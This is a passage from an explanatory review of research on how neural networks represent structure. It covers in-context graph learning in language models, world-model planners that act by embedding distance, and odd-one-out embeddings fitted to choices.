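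Park then added 100 invented cities, together called Atlantis, in the Atlantic and continued training the seven-task network on questions about them. Training on angle questions about Atlantis also improved the network's answers about Atlantis on the other tasks, while training on distance questions improved only its distance answers. Combining distances with a second task often gave worse results than training on the better of the two tasks alone. In these combined runs, a probe trained on the old cities misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much as in runs without the distance task, so the network had not stored the new cities on the same internal map as the old ones.

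A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so its mid-ocean location wasn't the cause. Networks that learned only the distance task also produced the most unusual arrangement, which suggests a link. Park stresses that this is only a correlation, from small networks of one design. But the seven-task network had a clean map before the new cities were added, and a plot of that map would not have shown that learning more distances could leave those cities off it.

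## Graphs and puzzle rules that a model picks up from its prompt

The networks in the last section learned about Atlantis through further training, which changed their weights. A language model can also pick up new relations between familiar words from its prompt alone, with its weights fixed. Any new arrangement of the words then has to appear in the model's activations. Researchers have found such arrangements but disagree about how they arise and whether models use them.

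### Sixteen words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to the word directly above, below, left or right, and listed the words along the way. Llama 3.1 8B received only this list, with no mention of a grid. To continue the walk correctly, it had to name a neighbour of the last word. Its accuracy was the total probability it gave to the valid neighbours.

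The researchers also used a ring of ten words and a honeycomb of 30. For the ring, the prompt consisted of randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk.

To get one vector per word, the researchers averaged the word's activations over its appearances among the last 50 words of the prompt, then plotted the vectors' first two principal components. With a short prompt the words had no particular order, but with a long one they formed the hidden grid. The arrangement also depended on the layer. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 of 32 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

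### Dirichlet energy on a ring of four

To measure how well the activations fit the graph, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between words that are neighbours on the graph:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average vector of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if not. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so every connection counts twice. (Some papers halve the result.)

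Suppose four words form a ring in the order apple, sand, math, plane and back to apple, and their vectors are the corners of a square in the same order, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each of the four connections has a squared distance of 2 and is counted twice, so the energy is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. If the vectors for "sand" and "math" swap places, two connections become diagonals with a squared distance of 4, and the energy rises to 24.

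| Positions of the four words | Energy | Energy as a share of the sum over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Around the square in ring order | 16 | 0.50 |
| "Sand" and "math" swapped | 24 | 0.75 |
| All at the same point | 0 | undefined |

The last row shows that a model could reach the lowest possible energy by giving every word the same vector, even though such vectors would be useless. Dividing the energy by the sum over all pairs, as in the right-hand column, prevents this. Park and colleagues instead rescaled the vectors to a standard spread and repeated their analysis, and got similar but noisier results.

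Low energy also explains why PCA displays the graph. A single coordinate with the values (1, 0, −1, 0) around the ring has an energy of 8, and its squares add up to 2, a ratio of 4. For the values (1, −1, 1, −1), the ratio is 8. If the words have to stay spread out, the lowest-energy arrangement uses the slow waves, which are the same cosine and sine lists that put the four seasons in a circle. Park and colleagues prove a version of this for any graph. In Llama, the first two components matched the predicted ones with absolute cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the honeycomb.

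They suggest that the model does something like energy minimisation as it reads. The theorem doesn't establish this, since any process that draws neighbours together lowers the energy. Their other evidence is that the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, as if the model had first worked out the graph and then used it.

Park and colleagues also ran a small intervention, shifting the activation of the last word so that its first two components matched those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without any change. Matching three components raised the figures to 77% and 68%. They call the causal relationship strong but incomplete. It is also hard to interpret, because the components that hold a word's position also help to tell the words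 apart. Changing them may cause the later layers to process "apple" as "math" and predict a neighbour of "math" without using a map of the graph.

### A shuffled week

Weekdays provide a harder test, because language models already arrange them in a circle. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a shuffled order and gave Llama pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the days in their usual order. The shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth components, where the energy fell as the prompt grew longer.

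The model's answers followed the smaller components. At first it predicted neighbours from the ordinary week, but it soon stopped, and once the prompt contained enough pairs it predicted neighbours from the shuffled ring. An analyst who looked only at the usual two-dimensional plot would have concluded that the prompt had changed nothing.

### Could copying produce the grid?

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes a simpler explanation for both the predictions and the picture. It involves two kinds of attention head, the separate units that make up an attention layer. A previous-token head copies information about each word to the position after it. An induction head uses this information to find which words followed the current word earlier, and makes the model more likely to predict those words again. If "bird" once followed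 "apple", the model is more likely to predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple". Such a prediction is always valid on the grid, because consecutive words in a walk are neighbours.

To test this, Arditi switched off some of Llama's 1,024 attention heads. Accuracy on long walks was normally about 90%. It fell to about 85% with 32 random heads off, about 40% with the 32 strongest induction heads off, and about 30% with the 32 strongest previous-token heads off. The grid disappeared from the plot only when the previous-token heads were off. With the induction heads off, the model still had a grid but predicted poorly, so the grid alone is not enough for accurate prediction.

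To show how previous-token heads could create the grid, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, PCA showed the grid. The ring of four makes it easy to see why. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost at right angles, so let the four words be vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, which makes every squared distance 2. After the step, "apple" and "sand" become

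$$\text{apple} + \tfrac12(\text{sand}+\text{plane}), \qquad \text{sand} + \tfrac12(\text{apple}+\text{math}).$$

Their difference is ½(apple − sand − math + plane), which has a squared length of 1. "Apple" and "math" have the same two neighbours, so the added parts cancel and their squared distance stays at 2. The four words therefore form a square in ring order, with sides of length 1 and diagonals of length $\sqrt2$. Averaging each word with its neighbours is enough to reproduce the ring, without any step that infers it.

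Arditi acknowledges that this explanation has gaps. Real heads transform the information they copy instead of adding it unchanged. And previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words.

Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026) tests whether the grid is only a by-product. Deleting the three dimensions of the activations that contained most of the grid reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random dimensions had no noticeable effect. When the 32 strongest previous-token heads were already off, deleting the grid's dimensions reduced accuracy further, from 28% to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how these heads help. However, the deleted dimensions also help to distinguish the 16 words, so some of the loss may come from the model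 confusing one word with another.

Copying exact word pairs can't explain every result. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a hidden grid where each square had four words on a shared topic, such as food or animals. Each visit to a square produced one of its words at random. The researchers left certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares out of the prompt. After a long prompt, the model still favoured valid words at these missing connections, though less strongly than at connections it had seen. It must have generalised somehow, but it may not have reconstructed the grid. Because the words on each square were related, an attention head that matched similar words instead of identical ones could have found a suitable continuation.

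### A short delay and a new rule

Continuing a walk is the one task that a model can do just by copying. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use the same structure for anything else. They call a representation "deployable" in a given situation if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and "inert" if it doesn't. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model, with 16 or 25 words arranged in a grid or a line. All four models generally formed the expected arrangement, although it sometimes appeared early and then deteriorated.

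The first experiment compared continuing a walk immediately with continuing it after a short delay. In one version, the walk began the model's own answer, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the model's answer. For each model and layout, the researchers chose the prompt length at which distances between activations best matched distances on the graph, then tried 1,000 random placements of the words. The models reliably named a valid neighbour when they could continue immediately, but struggled after the delay.

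The delay had not disrupted the arrangement. Dirichlet energy and the match between distances were about the same in both versions, and if anything slightly better with the delay. Prompts of 1,500 steps didn't help either.

The second experiment added examples of a rule after the walk, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. It usually saw ten examples, but it saw six for the two-row rule on the small grid, where only eight examples are possible.

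For rules that move one step, a model could guess at random among the neighbours it had seen in the walk. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word. The first word has only one neighbour, so the guess is always right. The other 14 have two neighbours each, so the guess is right half the time, and the overall accuracy is 53.3%.

| Layout | Accuracy from guessing a neighbour, one-step rule |
|---|---|
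| Line of 16 | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 | 52.1% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 31.2% |

All four models did poorly on the rules. Lepori and colleagues single out the 4 × 4 grid as a partial success, with about 40% accuracy on both the one-step and the two-step rule, but even this is not far above guessing. Knowing a word's neighbours doesn't help with the two-step rule, but elimination does. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words, since no word is both an input and an output. That leaves the word in the question and three others, and choosing randomly among those three would be right a third of the time.

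When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The researchers also compared the activations of the same words in the walk and in the examples. The Dirichlet energy was higher in the examples, which means the activations reflected the words' grid positions less clearly where the model had to use them.

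Copying would explain both failures. After the delay, the model is reading a formatting token instead of a word from the walk, so an induction head has no earlier neighbour to look up. In the examples of the rule, the preceding token is usually not a neighbour on the grid, so previous-token heads no longer bring neighbours' representations closer together. Lepori and colleagues didn't test this explanation or intervene on the activations. They base their claim that the grid is largely inert on the models' poor answers and the weaker arrangement in the examples.

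They also tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well with lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were close to perfect when the prompt described the layout, so the difficulty was again in working out the map from a walk or using it afterwards. All four models are from 2025, and the result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

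### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that the structure affects predictions, in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the mixture was equal, the principal components showed the grid and the ring in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying would have blended the two graphs into one. They did not check this by averaging random vectors with their neighbours on both graphs, as Arditi had done for one graph.

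Their energy measurements don't support the picture either. Lower normalised energy means a better fit, but in prompts with only the ring it rose from 0.785 for a short prompt to 0.828 for a long one, with an uncertainty of 0.076. By this measure, the arrangement had not improved.

They then ran two interventions. The first, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They prepared 200 pairs of prompts, each with a grid walk and a ring walk that ended on the same word. They copied the activation at this last word from the grid run into the ring run and measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours towards grid neighbours. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch), the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

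The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because an activation from layer 30 of 32 already contains most of the answer. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that late patches made the model favour grid neighbours even when the ring prompt had never shown the connection, and they take this as evidence against copying. But the patched activation came from a grid walk of 1,400 words, which almost certainly contained every connection many times. The model could have copied the neighbour from that walk before the researchers moved the activation.

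The second intervention is more convincing. It used the difference between the average activation over 1,000 grid prompts and the average over 1,000 ring prompts. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activation in new ring prompts moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it only 2%, and a vector made from shuffled grid and ring labels had almost no effect. The intervention had much less effect on connections that the prompt had not shown, so this direction seems to indicate which graph applies without supplying all the details.

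Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that two mechanisms work in parallel, one that copies observed steps and one that represents the whole graph. Their conclusion fits the results, including Ransome's, but so far the evidence is stronger for copying than for a complete internal graph.

### An order stated in words

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a rule instead of a walk. They told the models that the calendar had been redefined, listed the weekdays in a shuffled order, and asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Monday. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over differently worded questions about the same starting day. Then they used RSA to compare the distances between the seven averages with distances around the circle formed by the shuffled order and around the ordinary week.

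In Gemma 4 31B, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the ordinary one. The new order also dominated when the prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story about it. Qwen3.5-27B showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.67 and −0.01, but the ordinary order was stronger in Qwen3.5-9B (0.10 and 0.44), and Llama 3.1 8B did not form the new circle.

The prompt could even change the type of shape the activations formed. When it described the seven weekdays as a family tree, the weekdays' activations grouped by level in the tree, with a correlation of 0.67 in Gemma 4 31B. Relabelling the points on a stored circle could not have produced this grouping.

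To test whether the answers depended on these activations, David and Fomin replaced the activation of the day in the question with that of another day. If the question was about Monday and the replacement came from Thursday, the model named the day after Thursday. The two largest models did this every time, following the shuffled order when the prompt contained it and the real calendar when the prompt used that instead. Guessing would match a given order about 14% of the time.

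This shows that the model reads which day it is at that point and applies the order given in the prompt, but not that it uses the circle to do so. The prompt lists the new order, so the model could find Thursday in the list and copy the next entry. David and Fomin acknowledge that they have not identified the circle as the part of the activation that matters.

Questions about several steps suggest that the circle for the new order is of limited use to the model. Gemma 4 31B was always right about the next day in the new order, but averaged only 57% over questions of one to six steps when it had to answer immediately. With step-by-step reasoning, it got all of them right. For the real calendar, its immediate answers were close to perfect at every distance. Yet the two circles were almost equally clean, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 in a direct comparison. RSA therefore couldn't distinguish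 an order in which the model could jump several days ahead from one it had to follow a day at a time.

### Do the results conflict?

| Study | How the model receives the structure | What it has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A walk or pairs of neighbours | Continue at once | Succeeds with a long enough prompt |
| Lepori and colleagues | A walk or pairs of neighbours | Continue after a delay, or apply a new rule | Mostly fails |
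| Kowalyshyn and colleagues | Walks on two graphs | Continue at once | Changing activations shifts the choice of graph |
| David and Fomin | A rule in words | Name the item one or more steps away | Large models succeed at one step, but often need written reasoning for more |

The papers mostly test different uses of a model's activations. Activations can affect the next step of a walk without helping the model apply a rule about rows and columns, so the causal effects in Llama don't contradict the failures in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The success with stated rules doesn't contradict them either, because the models Lepori and colleagues tested also did much better when the prompt described the layout in words.

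Park's group and David and Fomin seem to disagree more directly about weekdays, since the ordinary week dominated in the Park study and almost vanished in the other. But Park and colleagues read the activations at the weekday names, where David and Fomin also found that the ordinary order was still present. In David and Fomin's study, the new order took over only towards the end of the sentence. The models also differed in size, and Park and colleagues used the one that failed to form the new circle from a stated rule.

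Whether the models use the arrangement itself to solve the tasks is still disputed. Every successful task in the table could be solved by copying, at least one step at a time. A direct test would be to restore the words' grid positions in Lepori and colleagues' examples and see whether the models then applied the rule, but none of the four studies did this.

### Puzzles grouped by the required action

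Prompts can also convey a rule through examples alone. In Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puzzles, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 such puzzles to study how models represent them. A program assembled each puzzle from a layout (the objects and their positions), a selector (which objects change) and an action (what happens to them, such as recolouring or removal). Each puzzle also belonged to one of 16 broader concepts, such as "inside and outside".

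The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B three examples of a puzzle and took the activation at the end of the third, when the model had all the information it needed to infer the rule. They repeated this with eight sets of examples and averaged the results to get one vector per puzzle. For each type of label, they then calculated how often a puzzle was closer to another with the same label than to one with a different label. A score of 50% would mean that the label had no relation to how the vectors were arranged.

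The puzzles grouped mainly by layout in early layers, but the required action became more important in later ones. The score for the required action rose from 61.6% at the start to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39 of 64, and ended at 70.5%. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B showed similar trends.

Puzzles with the same action might look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only puzzles with the same type of layout and similar colours, sizes and numbers of changed cells. The peak score fell only slightly, to 71.6%. These visual properties alone gave a score of about 60%. The model's later layers therefore seem to represent something about the action beyond the appearance of the grids, although the comparison could not control for every visual property.

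They also examined VARC, a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles. It learns an embedding for each puzzle, so they could read the vectors directly from its weights.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

VARC grouped the puzzles by action more clearly than Qwen, but it solved only 17.6% of the test grids, compared with Qwen's 63.5%. Solving a puzzle also requires finding the right objects and carrying out the action exactly. The scores for selectors were low in both networks. Qwen solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

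Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether Qwen or VARC uses this grouping, and they describe their evidence as correlational. They suggest moving a puzzle's activation towards the group for a different action and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. For example, the activation for a recolouring puzzle could be moved towards the removal group. If the model then deleted exactly the objects it should have recoloured, that would be good evidence that it uses this part of the activation to determine the action.

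## Control agents that plan by distance between embeddings

A language model's embeddings can represent a subject in an orderly way without the model using that structure, which is why the studies so far relied heavily on interventions. Some control agents are designed to select actions using the distance between embeddings, so we know from the start that changing those distances can change what the agent does.

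### Encoder, predictor and planner

These agents use a latent world model, which predicts future embeddings instead of future images. It has two trained parts. An encoder $f$ turns a camera image $o_t$ into an embedding $z_t = f(o_t)$, and a predictor $g$ estimates the embedding that will follow an action $a_t$:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t).$$

(Strictly, these vectors are activations, but everyone in this field calls them embeddings.)

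The user sets the task with a picture of the desired result, such as a block in its target position, and the encoder turns that picture into a goal embedding $z_g$. A planner then looks for the actions whose predicted end has the lowest cost,

$$C(a_1,\dots,a_H) = \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_g\rVert^2.$$

The planner usually draws 300 random action sequences, runs each through the predictor, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, and draws 300 new sequences that resemble those 30. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out some or all of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

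The planning cost contains no learned weights. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a version that averages the squared differences between embeddings over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so all 327,680 numbers count equally. The paper then replaces this version with a learned cost.

Stretching one axis of the embedding can change which plan the planner picks, because its distance formula can't compensate for the stretch as the later weights of an ordinary network can. Suppose one plan ends 0.5 from the goal along the first coordinate and another ends 0.8 from it along the second. Their squared distances from the goal are 0.25 and 0.64, so the planner picks the first plan. If we double the first coordinate, the squared distances become 1 and 0.64, and the planner picks the second.

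When the encoder and predictor are trained together, the encoder can learn to give every image the same embedding, which makes the predictor always right but the model useless. LeWorldModel, which Lucas Maes and colleagues introduced in March 2026, prevents this collapse with SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. The penalty spreads the embeddings out but doesn't determine which differences between images should put their embeddings far apart.

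Most of the experiments below use four simulated tasks. In TwoRoom, a dot must reach a point that may lie beyond a doorway. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a given pose. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in Cube, a gripper moves a cube.

### Straight directions and a torus

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) prevents collapse differently, by adding a third network that has to infer the action taken between two successive images from their embeddings. The network can't infer the action if all the embeddings are the same.

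The researchers first tried this on pictures of a single dot that the actions moved. The embeddings had 64 coordinates, but two principal components held nearly all the variance, and plotting those components for a grid of dot positions gave a nearly square grid. Each action also shifted the embedding by about the same step wherever the dot was, much like the parent-to-child step for Anna and Beth. When the researchers added a second dot that moved at random, the embeddings still had only two significant components. The second dot's position didn't help identify the action and couldn't be predicted, so encoding it would only have increased the error.

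In the four control tasks, positions again lay along roughly straight directions. The plot for TwoRoom was a map of both rooms, with an empty band where the wall stands. Reacher's two joint angles need a different shape. If a joint had a single coordinate running from 0° to 360°, then 1° and 359° would be at opposite ends, and the planner would treat two almost identical poses as far apart. A circle avoids this but takes two coordinates per joint, so the natural embedding of both angles is

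$$(\cos\theta_1,\ \sin\theta_1,\ \cos\theta_2,\ \sin\theta_2).$$

The second joint can turn through a full circle for every position of the first, so their combined positions form a torus in four dimensions. The surface of a doughnut in ordinary space is connected in the same way, but its outer rim is longer than its inner one. With four coordinates, both circles keep the same size everywhere.

A three-dimensional plot can show only three of the four coordinates. Without $\sin\theta_2$, the other three form a cylinder, with the first joint's circle as its cross-section and $\cos\theta_2$ as its height. A height of 0.5 could mean that the second joint is at 60° or 300°, so two different poses share each point of the surface. Ivashkov and colleagues saw cylindrical shapes in every three-dimensional plot they made, and found that a fourth principal component also had appreciable variance. Each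 angle was spread over all four components. This is unsurprising, because the four coordinates have equal variance when the angles are evenly distributed, so PCA won't necessarily separate the joints.

*Bilinear World Models* (Pariente, Boero et al., 2026) also reports positions along the leading components in TwoRoom and circles for angles in the other three tasks. Its model has the same type of encoder and the same requirement that the action be recoverable from two successive embeddings, so the agreement is probably better evidence about the effect of that requirement than about world models in general. Because the predictor consists of only four matrices, a gradient-based method could replace the random search, cutting planning time from minutes to between 0.7 and 3.1 seconds per task.

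The orderly shapes did not always improve planning. Ivashkov and colleagues compared their model with one that had the same encoder and predictor but used SIGReg. The SIGReg embeddings spread their variance over many components and looked much less orderly, yet the two models planned about equally well on TwoRoom, Reacher and Push-T when the goal was 25 steps away. For Reacher, where the torus had appeared, a linear probe recovered the joint angles more accurately from the SIGReg embeddings (R² of 0.999 against 0.946).

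The orderly model did better in Cube, with 84% success against 59%, and its performance fell less in TwoRoom when the goal was farther away. But the two training methods may differ in more than the shapes they produce, so this comparison can't show that the shapes caused the improvement.

### Information that barely affects the distance

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, the family of models that predict embeddings instead of pixels.) They started from a puzzle in LeWorldModel. A linear probe recovered Reacher's joint angles almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), but across pairs of images, the distance between embeddings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the difference between poses. For Cube, the correlation was zero.

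A probe can amplify a faint signal, but the planner's distance uses each coordinate at its original scale. Suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates. The first is irrelevant to the task and has variance 1, and the second holds the task state and has variance 0.01. A probe can multiply the second coordinate by 10 and recover the state exactly. For two random images, the expected squared difference in each coordinate is twice its variance, so the coordinates contribute 2 and 0.02 to the expected squared distance, and the state accounts for about 1% of the total. Hu and colleagues call a direction's expected contribution its metric leverage.

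Their method, SCALE, adds one term to LeWorldModel's training objective:

$$1 - \operatorname{corr}\left(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2,\ \lVert q_i - q_j\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $q_i$ is the task state in image $i$, such as the position and angle of the block, which the simulator supplies during training. The correlation is computed over 4,096 pairs of images at each step. This is close to using RSA as a training target. The planner doesn't change and still receives only images.

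After this training, the rank correlation rose on every task, and more of the task information moved into the leading principal components, which contribute most to the distance. Probes restricted to those components predicted the state much better than the same probes did for LeWorldModel.

Besides LeWorldModel, the comparison included a control called Aux and an earlier model, DINO-WM. Aux received the same information about the state but only had to make it recoverable by a small added network. DINO-WM takes its embeddings from a pretrained vision network that stays fixed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five search budgets, with the rank correlation in brackets.

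| Task | LeWorldModel | SCALE | Aux | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9 (0.13) | 68.3 (0.77) | 69.1 (0.18) | 51.7 (0.70) |
| Reacher | 78.8 (0.18) | 81.4 (0.53) | 80.0 (0.17) | 73.3 (0.46) |
| Cube | 64.3 (0.00) | 70.8 (0.56) | 68.4 (0.03) | 62.5 (0.46) |
| TwoRoom | 82.5 (0.41) | 92.7 (0.77) | 83.3 (0.41) | 98.2 (0.85) |
| PointMaze | 80.9 (0.52) | 83.4 (0.80) | 78.7 (0.52) | 90.4 (0.50) |

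SCALE beat LeWorldModel on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 points with one search method and by 0.3 to 11.7 points with another. Only the gain in TwoRoom is large compared with the variation between test sets, and each method had just two training runs. In Push-T and Cube, Aux made the state easier to read than SCALE did but barely changed the correlations, and SCALE outperformed Aux on four of the five tasks. Making information readable was therefore generally less useful than making the distance between embeddings reflect it.

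Push-T is the exception. Aux came out slightly ahead there despite a correlation of only 0.18, perhaps because it predicted future embeddings a little more accurately. DINO-WM had a correlation of 0.70 but did worst. Its prediction error was eight times that of LeWorldModel, and a good measure of distance to the goal helps little if the predicted endpoint is wrong.

More alignment could also lower the success rate. In PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, the success rate was 80.2% without the added term, 91.7% with a weight of 0.03, 83.4% with the standard weight of 0.1 and 75.2% with a weight of 1. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact best weight is uncertain.

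In *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, Jang and Ryoo (2026) left LeWorldModel unchanged but measured distance along only the most predictable directions. SIGReg pushes the variance of every direction towards 1, even when a direction has nothing to represent, and noise makes up the difference. If a coordinate has a variance of 1 and the part that carries over to the next step is $\lambda$ times its current value, that part has a variance of $\lambda^2$ and noise must supply the other $1-\lambda^2$. PCA couldn't find the predictable directions if all variances were perfectly equal, because its choice of axes would be arbitrary.

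This raised success by up to 54.7 points in TwoRoom and two mazes, where projecting onto random directions brought no comparable gain, but helped little in Push-T, Reacher and Cube.

### When a straight line is the wrong distance

A planner that measures straight-line distance can go wrong even if the embeddings map positions perfectly. Two points on either side of TwoRoom's wall are close together, but the dot has to go through the doorway to get from one to the other. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a further problem with LeWorldModel, found by computing the embedding distance to the goal from every position in the two rooms. In one example, this distance ranked positions well within 12 pixels of the goal, where its rank correlation with the length of the shortest path was 0.91, but over both rooms the correlation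 was −0.17. Some regions far from the goal had a lower embedding distance than their surroundings, and in every failed attempt the dot got stuck in a region far from the goal.

The embeddings contained the position, but on a curved surface that bends back towards itself. PCA folded the rooms on top of each other, and distances on its plot had a correlation of only 0.52 with real distances, compared with 0.83 for t-SNE and 0.92 for UMAP. The neighbour-preserving maps showed the overall layout better than PCA here, though the researchers could confirm this only because they knew the true positions.

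They then changed how the planner measures distance. They linked two embeddings from the training data if each was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and used the length of the shortest path through these links as the distance. With goals 75 steps away in TwoRoom, success rose from 27% to 95% without retraining. When they used straight-line distances between the same linked points, success reached only 41%.

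In another test, the simulator replaced the predictor, which removed prediction errors. The planner using straight-line distance solved 19% of a smaller set of these tasks, and the planner using the new distance solved all of them. This is unusually direct evidence that geometry affects behaviour, because the two planners shared the same encoder, predictions and search.

In Push-T, the new distance raised success on the farthest goals from 13% to 28%, and perfect predictions brought it to only 36%. Contact may be part of the reason success stayed low, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one that is holding it but can't lift the cube.

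The two fixes for TwoRoom may overlap. In language models, years lay along a rippled curve, where slow waves kept the years in rough order and fast waves added the bends. If LeWorldModel's surface is similar, its most predictable directions are probably the slow waves, so keeping only those directions would also flatten the surface.

### A coherent shape or a memorised list

An agent can also act well with embeddings that have no orderly shape, if nothing measures the distances between them. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) trained agents to follow instructions written in a formal logic, such as "carry the cube to one position, then to another, and never to a third". Each embedding represents a piece of the instruction, for instance "at position $(x, y, z)$". The network that chooses the actions takes the embedding as input, and no planner compares distances.

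The researchers tried two ways of producing these embeddings. The baseline divides the possible positions into bins and learns a separate row of numbers for each, as in an ordinary embedding table. PlatoLTL passes the coordinates through a small network shared by all positions. To compare the results, they ran PCA and computed the participation ratio from the variances $\lambda_i$ of the components,

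$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Three equal variances and no others give 3, so the ratio acts as a count of the dimensions in use.

For a robot arm that moves cubes, PlatoLTL's position embeddings formed a smooth shape and had a ratio of 2.6, close to the number of input coordinates, which was three. The baseline's ratios were 29 to 30 out of a possible 32, and its embeddings showed no visible relation between nearby positions. Much of this contrast comes from the design, since a small network with three inputs tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

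The baseline nevertheless did fairly well in a grid world where each bin was one square. Cloete and colleagues describe such an agent as having memorised "a dictionary of independent embeddings". PlatoLTL did better there, and far better in most of the other environments, where the baseline had too much to learn because every bin had its own row.

The robot arm also needed more than coherent embeddings to succeed. When PlatoLTL was rewarded only for completing instructions, its success rates were near zero, although its embeddings already formed smooth, separate shapes for positions, rotations and colours. Adding rewards for getting closer to each subgoal raised success rates to between 76% and 97%, but hardly changed the shapes for positions and rotations.

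## Embeddings fitted to a model's choices so that people can name the dimensions

Almost all the studies so far took their vectors from inside a network. Outsiders can't do that with most commercial models, because the companies don't release the weights or activations. Even with open models, a single coordinate of a vector rarely means anything. A method from psychology avoids both problems. Researchers have a model or a person make a very large number of simple choices, then fit an embedding that predicts the choices and has dimensions people can name.

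### Three objects and one choice

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair in the context of the third. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato. People may pair it with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine. If the other objects are a lipstick and a rock, people could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because they can throw either.

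Their method gives each object $i$ a vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ with no negative numbers and uses the dot product as the similarity of two objects. The probability that a participant picks $k$ as the odd one out is

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)}{\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)+\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k)+\exp(\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k)}.$$

Suppose three of the objects have these vectors. (The column names are only for convenience, since the fitting procedure produces numbered columns.)

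| Object | Food | Red | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Banana | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The strawberry and the banana have a dot product of 2.25, the strawberry and the fire engine 1.2, and the banana and the fire engine 0. Their exponentials are 9.49, 3.32 and 1, so the fire engine is the odd one out with a probability of 69%, the banana with 24% and the strawberry with 7%. The fire engine's vehicle score has no effect here, because a dimension counts only when two objects share it. If a yellow bus at (0, 0, 1.5) replaces the banana, the fire engine pairs with the bus and the strawberry becomes the odd one out, again at 69%.

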